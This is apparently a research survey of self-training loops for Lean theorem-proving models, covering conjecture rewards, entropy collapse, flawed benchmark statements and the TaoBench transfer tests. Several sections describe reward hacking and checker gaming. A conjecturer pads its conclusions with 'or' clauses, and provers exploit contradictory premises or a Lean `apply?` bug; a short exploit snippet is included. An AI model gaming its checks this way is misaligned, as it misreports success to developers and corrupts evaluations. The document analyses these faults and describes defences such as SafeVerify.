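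R_guide = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)).

A complexity of 3 or 4 sets R_guide to 0 regardless of the other marks. The highest possible rating is 8. Suppose the target is the sixth-power theorem from the section on sub-goals, and the conjecturer proposes one of these statements about x. The marks and success rates are invented:

| Invented conclusion | Attempts solved | R_solve | Relevance, complexity, redundancy | R_guide | R |
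|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x³ = 2x + 1 | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 4, 0, 0 | 7 | 5.25 |
| x⁵ = 5x + 3 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 5, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| x³ = 2x + 1, or x > 7, or x⁴ < 0 | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 4, 3, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x² + 1 > 0, with an unused premise | 5 of 8 | 0.375 | 1, 0, 1 | 3 | 1.1 |

The reward is the product of its two parts, so a conjecture has to score well on both. The claim about x⁵ would be the most useful, but it gets no reward until the prover can prove it at least occasionally. A reward based on difficulty alone would give the conjecture with three alternatives in its conclusion the same score as the first conjecture.

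### Results against reinforcement learning alone

Bailey and colleagues first tuned three training methods without a conjecturer and used the best one as their baseline. This was the method in step 3, applied only to the 3,323 problems. Expert iteration performed almost as well.

They also estimated where each method would level off, by fitting the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ).

R(C) is the share of problems solved at least once after C attempts, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the level the curve approaches. M is the number of attempts needed to reach half of the total gain, and B sets how quickly the curve rises. The fitted A for the full method is 67.1%, 7% higher than the baseline's. The full method passed the baseline's fitted limit in fewer than 80 rounds. It also outperformed parallel sampling from the untrained model, and it overtook STP after about a million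 attempts.

The baseline left 1,346 problems unsolved after 4 million attempts. The full method solved almost 10% of these, about 130, in 8 million attempts. This is direct evidence that the loop can solve problems from which reinforcement learning alone gets no signal, but the comparison favors the full method. It had twice as many attempts, and the researchers selected the problems because one baseline run had failed on them. A second baseline run would probably have solved some of them by chance. The fitted curves do not have this selection problem, and the full method stays ahead at equal numbers of attempts, so the advantage is real even if the 10% figure overstates it.

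After 6.3 million attempts, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the problems than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solves with four attempts per problem. By then, the small model had trained on these problems for about 200 rounds, making eight attempts at each problem per round, or roughly 1,600 attempts per problem. Bailey and colleagues use the large model as a reference point, and the result does not mean that the small model had become the better prover.

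They also looked back at the last 300 problems that the loop solved. As the prover came closer to solving a problem, more of the statements invented for it were suitable for training. This would happen if the invented statements led to the solution, but also if the prover were improving for other reasons, since a better prover solves more of the invented statements as well as the target problem.

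### Removing one part at a time

Bailey and colleagues repeated the run with parts of the method removed. Each of the other versions in the table differs from the one without a guide in essentially one respect:

| Version | Conjecturer sees an unsolved target | Conjecturer learns | Guide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | yes | yes | yes | 67.1% (fitted limit) |
| No guide | yes | yes | no | 65.5% (fitted limit) |
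| Frozen conjecturer | yes | no | no | between the baseline and the version without a guide |
| No target | no | yes | no | no better than the baseline |

The largest effect comes from showing the conjecturer an unsolved problem. Without a target, it learned to write many problems of the right difficulty, but training on them did not improve results on the 3,323 target problems. Appropriate difficulty is evidently not enough to make the generated problems useful. In Chen and Li's theorem graph, a conjecturer without a target can keep finding new neighbours without getting any closer to the theorems people want to prove.

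Freezing the conjecturer showed that it needs to keep learning. A frozen conjecturer still helped at first, but it kept drawing from the same range of problems, which the prover soon mastered. Useful problems became scarce, and the loop turned back into ordinary reinforcement learning. AlphaProof also used a fixed model to generate variations at test time, but keeping the model fixed may matter less there because the training concentrates on one problem for a few days.

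From about 4 million attempts, the conjecturer without the guide produced far more problems that the prover could solve some of the time. But over 80% of these problems had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the original problems, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Such a statement is true if any one of its clauses is, so much of the difficulty probably lies in finding the right clause in a long list. The prover can then have a moderate success rate on these problems while learning little mathematics from them.

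The effect on the solve rate was much smaller. The 1.6-point gap in the fitted limit corresponds to about 53 problems, and the fit has an uncertainty of about 1.1 points. The full method was ahead at every stage of training, so a small real benefit is likely, but most of the gain over the baseline came without the guide. The benefit might grow in a longer run, since the collapse began only around the middle of this one.

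The guide also works partly because its designers read the invented problems during a long trial run and adjusted its instructions to correct the faults they found. The rule that sets the rating to 0 for a convoluted set of alternatives addresses the fault that appears without the guide. A conjecturer trained for longer might develop a fault that the rubric doesn't cover, and the guide could not adapt because it does not learn. Bailey and colleagues expect that the hardest problems will need a guide that learns which intermediate problems lead to solutions.

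### Entropy collapse

The conjecturer can also stall because of how the prover trains. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of token i.

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and a split of 99% to 1% gives 0.06. In entropy collapse, the average entropy falls so far that repeated attempts at a theorem are nearly identical.

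Bailey and colleagues saw this when they trained the prover with CISPO, a relative of GRPO that also scores attempts against others in the same group. Entropy fell quickly, and CISPO ranked last among the three methods tested without a conjecturer. Adding the conjecturer and the guide to CISPO left its fitted limit essentially unchanged.

The reason is that the conjecturer's reward depends on variety in the prover's attempts. Suppose a problem has two plausible openings and only one leads to a proof. A prover that tries each half the time will both succeed and fail in 99% of groups of eight attempts. If it tries the wrong opening 99% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 92% of groups. If it nearly always tries the right one, all eight nearly always succeed. R_solve is 0 whether all eight fail or all eight succeed, so the conjecturer learns nothing and the prover gets no better problems.

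With the method in step 3, entropy stayed stable and the invented problems kept a range of success rates. The two models seem to help each other, because entropy fell slowly when the same method was used on the original problems alone. CISPO can still be used to train provers, as Mistral AI did with Leanstral 1.5. Bailey and colleagues suggest that an entropy bonus or a penalty for moving away from the base model might prevent the collapse, but they tested neither.

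### Rewards for single steps

The experiments so far reward only whole proofs. Lean can also report which tactic failed, and *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) adds this information to GRPO. In a correct proof, every tactic scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the faulty tactic and all later ones score −0.1. The method then subtracts the average success rate on the theorem and applies the result to the first token of each tactic, which usually names the tactic and so determines the kind of step.

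When the prover proves a theorem in a quarter of its attempts, the method gives the tactics of a correct proof an extra +0.75. In a failed proof, it gives sound tactics −0.30 and faulty ones −0.35, so it hardly distinguishes between them. The method makes more of a difference when every attempt fails, because GRPO then provides no training signal, while this method still gives sound tactics −0.05 and faulty ones −0.1. These penalties can steer the model away from errors, but they don't give it a correct proof to learn from.

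Kim and Yun trained two 7-billion-parameter provers on 10,000 problems from STP's data. These are the results with 64 attempts:

| Starting model | Test set | Before | GRPO | GRPO with tactic rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP | miniF2F | 56.7% | 57.9% | 59.2% |
| STP | ProofNet | 19.1% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, fine-tuned on STP's data | miniF2F | 57.2% | 57.4% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, fine-tuned on STP's data | ProofNet | 17.7% | 17.6% | 18.5% |

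The best improvement over GRPO, 1.3 points on miniF2F, is about three problems, and repeated evaluations of one model varied by up to one point. Tactic rewards may help a little, but 64 attempts are too few to tell whether they add new proofs. The version with both kinds of reward ended with the lowest entropy and the best scores, so a fall in entropy is not always harmful. It becomes a collapse when it leaves too little variety for further learning.

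The way a developer cuts up correct proofs can matter more. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Supervision Granularity*, fine-tuned a general 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on the same verified proofs in different forms. One model learned to predict single tactics and another to write whole proofs. A third learned segments, which end wherever the number of open goals changes. The tactics that prove one sub-goal, for example, often form a segment. The success rates on miniF2F, averaged over five runs, were:

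| Source of the proofs | Single tactics | Segments | Whole proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| STP | 63.1% | 64.8% | 61.6% |
| Lean Workbook | 59.0% | 60.9% | 54.7% |
| NuminaMath-LEAN | 63.1% | 66.3% | 55.9% |

Segments were 2 to 3 points better than single tactics with every source. But on test theorems from the same source as the training proofs, segments gained only 0.4 points with NuminaMath-LEAN and lost about half a point with the other two sources. Xu and colleagues did one round of fine-tuning on existing proofs, so nobody yet knows whether the advantage would grow over the rounds of a training loop.

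### Small models and familiar problems

All the Lean provers in these experiments had about 7 billion parameters, and most wrote short proofs in one go. He and colleagues cut off attempts at 512 tokens, while Leanstral 1.5 can use up to 4 million tokens per attempt. An agentic prover that explores for hours can vary its attempts in many more ways, which might make entropy collapse rarer. He and colleagues caution that GRPO may behave differently in models that reason at length. Bailey and colleagues expect a larger conjecturer to write better stepping stones, but it might also find ways around the guide sooner.

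The experiments use similar problems. Lean Workbook and the Goedel-Prover statements are both machine-translated exercises, largely at school and competition level. The 3,323 problems may not have been new to the model at the start, because DeepSeek had included the Goedel-Prover team's data in its practice pool. The uncertainty of 1.1 points in the fitted limits comes from refitting the curve to parts of a single run, so it doesn't include variation between runs.

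Bailey and colleagues counted success only on the problems that the loop trained on. That is the right measure for someone who wants those particular theorems proved, but it does not show whether the prover has become better at mathematics in general, and the invented problems may help only with the targets they were based on. A direct test would hide a random third of the 3,323 problems from both the prover and the conjecturer, run the loop on the rest, and compare the trained and untrained models on the hidden third with several thousand attempts each.

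## Audits: false formal statements and proofs that rely on flaws in the checker

All the training loops and experiments described so far count a theorem as proved when Lean accepts a proof. That works only if the formal statement means the same as the original problem and the software around Lean's kernel reports the result correctly. People who read the statements and rechecked the proofs have found failures of both kinds.

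### False and trivial statements

Suppose a problem asks for a proof that n³ + 2n is at least 3 for every positive integer n, and the translation leaves out the word "positive":

```lean
theorem at_least_three (n : ℕ) : 3 ≤ n ^ 3 + 2 * n := by
  sorry
```

Lean's natural numbers start at 0, where the expression equals 0, so the statement is false. A loop that keeps unproved statements in its pool will waste proof attempts on this one in every round.

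The same omission can also make a statement trivial. The next problem is to show that 30 is the smallest positive integer divisible by both 6 and 10:

```lean
theorem least_common (n : ℕ) (hpos : 0 < n) (h : 6 ∣ n ∧ 10 ∣ n)
    (hmin : ∀ m < n, ¬ (6 ∣ m ∧ 10 ∣ m)) : n = 30 := by
  exact (hmin 0 hpos ⟨dvd_zero 6, dvd_zero 10⟩).elim
```

The premise `hmin` is meant to rule out smaller positive numbers, but it also rules out 0. Since 0 is divisible by every number, the premises contradict each other, and the one-line proof only has to apply `hmin` to 0. The same line would prove that n = 31. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a real case in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. An early version had a premise about the smallest period of a sequence that did not exclude a period of 0.

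If a prover exploits such a mistake on every attempt, the usual difficulty filters remove the problem. Mistakes that a prover finds only occasionally are probably more harmful, because those problems pass the filters and each success trains the model to look for contradictions instead of proving the theorem.

### How common the errors are

Lin and colleagues report that people checked a sample from the first Goedel-Prover's statement set and found that over 80% of the unsolved problems were wrongly formalised. The error rate for the whole set must be lower, because correct statements leave the unsolved group when the prover proves them, while false ones stay. If 20 statements in 100 are false and the prover proves 95% of the others, 24 remain unsolved, and 83% of those are false. A better prover would leave an even higher share of false statements. This fits Dong and Ma's hand check of 20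 unproved Lean Workbook statements, of which only seven were provable.

Bailey and colleagues had already filtered the same Goedel statements, but GPT-5 mini still rejected 1,677 of the 5,000 in their sample, leaving 3,323. If all the rejections were correct, a run on all 5,000 would have wasted about a third of its attempts. But the rejections came from a single language model, which may have rejected some hard but provable problems.

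Test sets also contain errors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a machine-checkable certificate of an error. Half of the 398 concern axioms in ProverBench, DeepSeek's own set of 325 problems. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so contradictory axioms let a model prove anything, as Rute and Zhu (2025) pointed out on the Lean community's forum. The totals do not give an error rate, because many warnings are harmless and several versions contain the same problems.

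These errors can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with certified defects. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 7-billion-parameter model and a Kimina prover had solved none of the uncorrected versions, but solved three and two of the corrected ones, respectively. Repairing ProofNet statements that were weaker than the original problems lowered scores. Zhu found a miniF2F test problem whose incorrect formalisation DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had apparently exploited.

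Stronger provers have begun to find such errors themselves. Moalla and colleagues ran their system on 236 open problems from Formal Conjectures, a collection of research conjectures written in Lean. It found short disproofs of several entries, which showed that their formal statements were wrong. One of these was the Poincaré conjecture, which was proved in the early 2000s but whose formal version lacked a hypothesis. The collection now has corrected versions of most of these entries. Erdős Problem 124 had the opposite kind of error. Its formal statement was weaker than Erdős had intended, which allowed Aristotle to find a trivial proof.

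### Better translations, judges and negations

Lin and colleagues trained a new translation model, Goedel-Formalizer-V2, by expert iteration. They began with 50,000 translations by Claude Sonnet 4, along with its reasoning. In each round they kept only translations that compiled and that language models judged faithful to the original. On 300 olympiad-style problems, 228 of the new model's translations passed, compared with 161 for Kimina's translation model. About a quarter of the new model's translations still failed. If language models also graded this test, the comparison is biased towards the new model, because it was trained on translations that such judges had approved.

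Language models are better at flagging possible errors than at confirming them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two models on 92 problems with known labels, asking about six kinds of error in each. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its flags were correct. A developer with a million statements can discard every flagged one, including those flagged wrongly, but the maintainer of a 100-problem benchmark can't spare that many good problems, so a person has to review each flag.

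A proof of a statement's negation is much stronger evidence that the statement is false than a judge's opinion. AlphaProof also looks for such proofs. Goedel-Prover-V2's training set includes the negations of harvested goals. It also includes the negations of invented problems that the judges considered false, so a proof can confirm the judges' verdict.

Trying to prove the negation does not expose the error in `least_common`, which is true only because its premises contradict each other. A prover can detect this kind of error by replacing the conclusion with `False` and finding a proof. Rute (2025) recommended this test for ProverBench in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* and credited it to the first DeepSeek-Prover paper. Neither test detects a statement that is true and has consistent premises but leaves out half of the original problem.

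### The cardinal-number proofs

Even when the formal statement is correct, the checker can accept an incomplete proof. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* reported that its 7-billion-parameter model solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the larger model did not, raising the combined total from 49 to 62. The smaller model often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that converts cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of finite and infinite sets, to ordinary whole numbers. The paper presented this as a skill the model had discovered through reinforcement learning.

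The paper's appendix contained two of these proofs. A day after the release, Lean users in a forum thread on *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* noticed that both used `apply?`, a tactic that searches Mathlib for theorems that might help. If the search finds nothing that finishes the proof, `apply?` closes the goal with a hidden `sorry`. Lean should then warn that the proof is incomplete, but versions up to 4.12 had a defect that could suppress the warning. Zhu reduced it to a very short example:

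```lean
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type*
  apply?
```

DeepSeek used Lean 4.9.0, which gives no error or warning for this "proof" of a contradiction. `Type*` introduces a universe level, an internal parameter of Lean's type system, that the theorem's statement does not fix. Combined with `apply?`, this makes Lean silently drop the theorem, so the kernel never checks it. `Cardinal.toNat` introduces the same kind of unfixed level, which explains why cardinal numbers appeared in proofs that did not need them. Huajian Xin, who had worked on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, wrote in the thread that its checker relied on Lean's warning messages and that version 2 should use the same mechanism. Such a checker counts a proof as correct if Lean prints no error or warning.

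The two published proofs therefore relied on a defect in Lean's front end, not in its kernel. A forum member tested both in Lean 4.9.0 and found them incomplete, and *LeanTree* (2025) also classifies them as incorrect. In August 2025, forum members reported that DeepSeek had revised its paper to acknowledge that several of the small model's PutnamBench passes relied on the bug. Some of the 13 extra proofs may still be valid, but they are no longer good evidence of a new skill.

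The published solutions to miniF2F's validation problems included a third faulty proof. DeepSeek later removed it and lowered one category of its results from 18 of 18 to 17 of 18. The proof may have come from the 7-billion-parameter prover that filled in sketches during the curriculum stage, since the original paper attributes most of the validation results to that stage. One forum member instead took the proof as evidence that the large model had also used the bug. The miniF2F test score did not change.

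The large model's PutnamBench total did change, but because of two misformalised problems rather than the defect in Lean. George Tsoukalas, who maintains the benchmark, rechecked all 49 submitted proofs with an independent tool called SafeVerify, and they all passed. When he compared the formal statements with the original problems, however, he found that two contained errors that made them much too easy. After DeepSeek received the corrected statements, the total fell to 47 of 657.

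The released 7-billion-parameter model still writes such proofs. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) gives an example for a 1997 Putnam competition problem, in which a series of `try` commands ends with `apply?`. The proof passed a scan for `sorry`, but a check of its axioms revealed the gap. Without the `apply?` branch, the proof no longer compiled.

### How a loop amplifies a flaw

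A training loop treats a false success exactly like a real one. Suppose a trick fools the checker on any theorem, and the model happens to use it in one of every 10,000 attempts. The share of accepted proofs that use the trick then depends on how often the model finds a genuine proof:

| Chance of a genuine proof per attempt | Share of accepted proofs that use the trick |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% |
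| 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0% | 100% |

The checker exploit is most common among accepted proofs of the hardest theorems, which are the proofs developers most want the model to learn from. On a false theorem, every accepted proof uses it. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning generated 8,192 proofs per step, so an exploit that appears in about one in 8,000 proofs would turn up about once per step. If it were the only success in a group of 32, GRPO would give it the maximum advantage of +5.57. Training would then make the model use the exploit more often, and the reported success rate would rise.

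`apply?` did not become common in DeepSeek's models in this way. Of the 439 published miniF2F solutions, only the one faulty proof used it. The trick may have stayed rare because it required two unusual elements in the same proof, and DeepSeek may have stopped training before it could spread.

A training loop that also tries to prove the negations of statements has a built-in way to detect some invalid proofs. If the checker accepts proofs of both a statement and its negation, at least one proof must be invalid, unless Lean's logic itself is inconsistent.

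### Independent re-checking

SafeVerify, which a forum member built, compares two compiled files. One contains the trusted statement with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the other contains the model's submission. As Morrison and Rute (2025) describe it, the tool checks three things:

- The kernel accepts the proof when the tool runs it again.
- The proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.
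- The theorem is identical to the trusted one.

The tool's developer adapted it to Lean 4.9.0 and ran it on DeepSeek's miniF2F solutions. The tool rejected the faulty proof because the compiled submission did not contain the theorem. The other proofs passed, although one needed a computer with more memory.

The comparison with a trusted statement also catches a different trick. Rute (2025) showed that a few words of Lean can redefine addition as multiplication, after which 1 + 0 = 0 has a valid proof. His two posts make it possible to compare the main checks:

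| Check | Theorem dropped because of `apply?` | Addition redefined |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling the file | misses it | misses it |
| Rerunning the kernel on the compiled file | misses it | misses it |
| `#print axioms` | catches it | misses it |
| Comparison with the trusted statement | catches it | catches it |

The kernel check misses the first problem because the compiled file does not contain the dropped theorem. `#print axioms` catches it only by reporting that the theorem does not exist.

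According to SafeVerify's page on Reservoir (Lean's package index), Lean can run code while it compiles a file, so a submission could tamper with the computer before SafeVerify starts. The suggestion there is to compile in a sandbox, which limits what the code can reach. Comparator's extra kernels are a further safeguard because, according to Lean (2026), disagreements between independently written kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone.

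SafeVerify's developer recommends using the strictest available check during training, even though it slows the loop. Rechecking only the final benchmark proofs would correct the score, but by then the model may have spent many rounds learning from invalid proofs.

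## Paired tests: does skill carry over from Mathlib to other definitions?

A prover trained only on faithful statements and valid proofs would still have practised almost entirely on Mathlib's definitions. Mathematicians often need other definitions, for example when a research project defines objects that Mathlib lacks or a textbook builds familiar objects from scratch. The definitions and conventions used to formalise a piece of mathematics are called its definitional framework. To find out how much a prover depends on Mathlib's framework, researchers can pose the same problems in two frameworks and compare the scores.

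### How a loop can narrow itself

Translation models use Mathlib's definitions to write the statements in the practice pool. Lean checks the proof attempts with one version of Mathlib installed. Provers that look things up, such as Seed-Prover 1.5 and OProver, search Mathlib or a collection of proofs that already use it. Only attempts that succeed in this setting are used to train the next round.

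Suppose a model has two ways to prove a statement about limits. It can apply a library theorem, which works in 40% of attempts, or argue directly from the definition, which works in 10%. At first it tries each equally often, so four fifths of the accepted proofs use the library theorem. If each new model copies the proportions among the latest accepted proofs, the odds in favour of the library theorem quadruple every round. The last column shows what happens on a similar statement outside Mathlib, where only the direct argument works:

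| Round | Attempts that use the library theorem | Success rate on the Mathlib statement | Success rate on the other statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 1 | 80% | 34% | 2% |
| 2 | 94% | 38% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 98% | 40% | 0.15% |

In this calculation, the model improves on Mathlib and gets worse elsewhere, although every training example was correct. But the calculation leaves out the skills that both kinds of proof share. Practice on Mathlib also teaches a model Lean's syntax, algebra and how to plan proofs. If that makes its direct arguments succeed much more often, it can improve in both settings. We therefore need to measure whether a training loop narrows a prover's abilities.

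### The same concept in two frameworks

The usual test case is *Analysis I*, the textbook by Terence Tao whose Lean version Aristotle also worked through. Here is what it means for a function f to converge to L at the point x₀ within a set X, first in a condensed form of Tao's definition and then in Mathlib's terms:

```lean
import Mathlib

def ConvergesTo (X : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ) (L x₀ : ℝ) : Prop :=
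  ∀ ε > 0, ∃ δ > 0, ∀ x ∈ X, |x - x₀| < δ → |f x - L| < ε

def ConvergesToMathlib (X : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ) (L x₀ : ℝ) : Prop :=
  Filter.Tendsto f (nhdsWithin x₀ X) (nhds L)
```

Students learn the first definition. The second uses filters, an abstract way of expressing "for all points close enough to x₀" that lets one library theorem cover limits at a point, limits at infinity and limits of sequences. The two definitions are equivalent, but they lead to different proofs. For example, the squeeze theorem says that if g lies between f and h, and f and h both converge to L, then so does g. With Tao's definition, a prover takes a δ that works for f and one that works for h, and uses the smaller. With Mathlib's, it restates the inequalities in terms of filters and applies a library theorem.

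*TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave both versions to the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The model proved Tao's version in 2 of 128 attempts and Mathlib's in none.

Their other worked example had the opposite result, by a much larger margin. The theorem is backwards induction, which says that if a property holds for n, and holds for m whenever it holds for m + 1, then it holds for every number up to n. The 32-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 proved this in 64 of 128 attempts with Mathlib's natural numbers and in none with Tao's. Tao defines a new type of natural number with its own addition, and defines "m is at most n" to mean that n = m + a for some a. Mathlib's theorems and arithmetic tactics do not apply to the new type, so the prover has to establish basic facts about addition and order before starting the induction.

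### How TaoBench pairs its exercises

TaoBench consists of 150 exercises from the Lean version of the textbook, each written in both Tao's form and Mathlib's. For Tao's form, a program listed everything that an exercise refers to, and an AI agent copied the relevant definitions from the textbook's source files until the exercise compiled on its own. The agent had to copy definitions rather than write its own because models that aimed only for compilation sometimes trivialised the exercise. For example, a model could define "is a Cauchy sequence" as true.

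GPT-5.1, which could search the web, then rewrote each exercise with Mathlib's definitions. Lean checked that the result compiled, and GPT-5.1 judged whether it was equivalent to the original. More rewrites failed the equivalence check (154) than failed to compile (79).

Three people who had taken a comparable analysis course and knew Lean reviewed the pairs. They judged 108 fully equivalent and 31 nearly equivalent, meaning that the definitions differed slightly but the purpose of the exercise and the method of proof stayed the same. They corrected the other 11. *TaoBench* reports this figure of 11 in its appendix, but its main text says the reviewers found and corrected 33 translation problems. GPT-5 Pro also graded the translations, and one reviewer checked its proposals. On the 30 pairs that all three reviewers judged, they agreed closely. No pair was proved equivalent in Lean, so some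 subtle differences may remain.

### The scores

The specialised provers had 128 attempts per exercise and the general-purpose models had eight. In the last column, the prompt left out Tao's definitions:

| Model | Mathlib form | Tao's form | Drop in points | Tao's form, definitions left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 72.7% | 49.3% | 23.3 | 30.7% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 70.7% | 37.3% | 33.3 | 27.3% |
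| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 69.3% | 41.3% | 28.0 | 29.3% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, no reasoning | 54.7% | 38.0% | 16.7 | 27.3% |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 50.0% | 22.0% | 28.0 | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.0% | 47.3% | 22.7 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.7% | 52.0% | 12.7 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.7% | 46.0% | 14.7 | – |

The five results for specialised provers fall by an average of 26 percentage points. The larger Goedel-Prover is only 2 points better than the smaller one in Mathlib form but 12 points better in Tao's, so size helps more with the unfamiliar definitions.

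The drop is much larger on exercises that need many local definitions. On the 35 exercises that need none, the provers average 68.1% in Mathlib form and 67.1% in Tao's. On the 34 that need at least ten, they average 53.4% in Mathlib form and 6.4% in Tao's.

Leaving the local definitions out of the prompt lowered every score, although Taylor and colleagues conclude that such definitions can be actively harmful to a prover. The exercises that the provers still solved needed either no local definitions or a few that resemble Mathlib's.

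Their results by chapter show that most of the drop comes from one subject. The chapter on set theory supplies 64 of the 150 exercises, and the provers do far worse there in Tao's form. The table gives the number of exercises solved:

| Model | Set theory (64), Mathlib form | Set theory (64), Tao's form | Other chapters (86), Mathlib form | Other chapters (86), Tao's form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 52 | 25 | 57 | 49 |
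| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 52 | 15 | 54 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 50 | 19 | 54 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, no reasoning | 45 | 16 | 37 | 41 |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 45 | 8 | 30 | 25 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51 | 41 | 46 | 37 |

Set theory accounts for 83% of the specialised provers' total loss. They lose 50 percentage points there, while GPT-5.1 loses 16. In the other chapters they lose about 8 points on average, slightly less than GPT-5.1, which loses 10. The provers' extra weakness is therefore concentrated in the chapter that replaces the most basic notions. On the real numbers, the largest Goedel-Prover did slightly better in Tao's form, proving 19 of 25 exercises compared with 17 in Mathlib's.

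### What else could cause the drop

Taylor and colleagues attribute the gap to unfamiliar definitions, but the two forms differ in other ways too. For example, the prompts in Tao's form are longer because they contain the local definitions. TaoBench has no test that adds irrelevant text of the same length to the Mathlib prompts, which would show how much length matters.

In Tao's form, the prover also loses the library. The prompt includes what an exercise needs to compile, but not every earlier theorem that would help prove it. A student who reaches the exercise on reverse induction has already proved that addition is commutative, while the prover may have to prove it again. This extra work would slow down any prover, however well it adapts to new definitions. The provers were also limited to 8,192 tokens of reasoning, which probably hurts more when a proof has to start from the basics.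 Goedel-Prover-V2 allowed about 30,000 tokens for a proof.

Neither the Lean version nor the general style of the textbook can explain much of the difference in scores, because scores on exercises without local definitions are nearly equal in the two forms. The version could have mattered because Tao's form needs Lean 4.23 or later, and the tested provers were trained on older versions.

The general-purpose models drop as well, and DeepSeek-V3.2's drop is almost as large as that of the bigger Goedel-Prover. The training data for general-purpose models also includes a lot of Mathlib and very little of Tao's book, so their drop does not rule out an effect of familiarity. But because they drop too, a gap between the two forms is not evidence that self-training in particular does harm.

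### Before and after training

Measuring the effect of training requires testing the same model on both forms of the exercises before and after. TaoBench did not include Qwen3-32B, the model Goedel-Prover-V2-32B started from, and the scores after training are consistent with very different amounts of carry-over. If Qwen3-32B could solve 25% of the exercises in Mathlib form and 5% in Tao's, training would have added 48 points in Mathlib form and 44 in Tao's, so nearly all of the gain would have carried over. If it could solve 25% in both forms, training would have added 48 points and 24, so half of the gain would have carried over.

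No published study appears to make this comparison. In *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?*, Nabi, Vogl and Nabi (2026) tested the Goedel provers alongside the Qwen3 models those provers were trained from, but only on miniF2F, where every statement uses Mathlib's definitions.

The nearest thing to it is a test on real research projects. *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) takes tasks from 27 Lean projects that formalise research mathematics. Each model is given the beginning of a project file, with the project's own definitions, and has one attempt to write the next definition, statement or proof. Of the 250 proofs, Qwen3-32B completed 9.6% and the 32-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover completed 24.4%, the best result of the seven models.

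Goedel-Prover's training thus more than doubled the success rate on proofs outside Mathlib. Goedel-Prover did slightly worse than Qwen3-32B at writing definitions that match the project's own (8.3% compared with 11.0%, a difference of four definitions out of 145), but better at writing theorem statements (28.8% compared with 22.0%). The test cannot measure how much of the gain carried over from Mathlib, because the tasks have no Mathlib counterparts and the projects build on Mathlib. Part of Goedel-Prover's training also came from DeepSeek's proofs, so the gain is not due to self-training alone.

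### Earlier tests on new material

Researchers have long worried that provers just repeat what they have seen. An early test, future-mathlib, used theorems added to Mathlib after the training data was collected. It could show whether a prover handled new theorems, but most of those theorems relied on Mathlib's own definitions.

Hu, Zhu and Welleck (2024) built *miniCTX*, a benchmark of 762 theorems from six sources, including research projects, a textbook and a physics library, in which the prover can read the part of the file before the theorem. They fine-tuned two copies of a small model, with 1.3 billion parameters, on human-written proofs from Mathlib. One learned to predict a tactic from the current goal alone, while the other also saw the preceding text of the file. On miniCTX, the goal-only model proved 19.5% of the test theorems and the model that also saw the file proved 35.9%. On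 miniF2F they were nearly equal, at 32.8% and 33.6%.

Both copies trained only on Mathlib, yet one learned to use definitions and lemmas from other projects. The format of a prover's training examples can therefore narrow its skill, as can the library they come from. Most whole-proof provers train on isolated statements below a standard header, so they get little practice at reading new definitions. Hu and colleagues did not train the model on its own proofs, so their test does not show what repeated rounds of such training would do.

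Later self-trained provers can do well on such material. Seed-Prover scored 81.8% on miniCTX-v2, a later version of the benchmark. But it also revises its proofs using feedback from Lean, so without a score for its starting model, we can't tell how much its training contributed.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FormalML*, tested sub-goals instead of whole theorems. They took 4,937 of them from two Lean libraries on the theory of machine learning, one about optimisation and one about probability. Most correspond to a single line of the human proof. With 32 attempts, the results for some of the provers in this report were:

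| Prover | FormalML sub-goals proved |
|---|---|
| STP | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, no reasoning | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 59.3% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 49.3% |
| Kimina-Prover Preview, 7 billion parameters | 45.7% |
| Goedel-Prover, first version | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, with reasoning | 39.5% |

A combination of six of Lean's automatic tactics, with no language model, proved 48.7%. The provers rank very differently on miniF2F, where the second Goedel-Prover is far ahead of STP and reasoning helps DeepSeek's model. Long reasoning seems to suit competition problems better than routine steps in a long proof.

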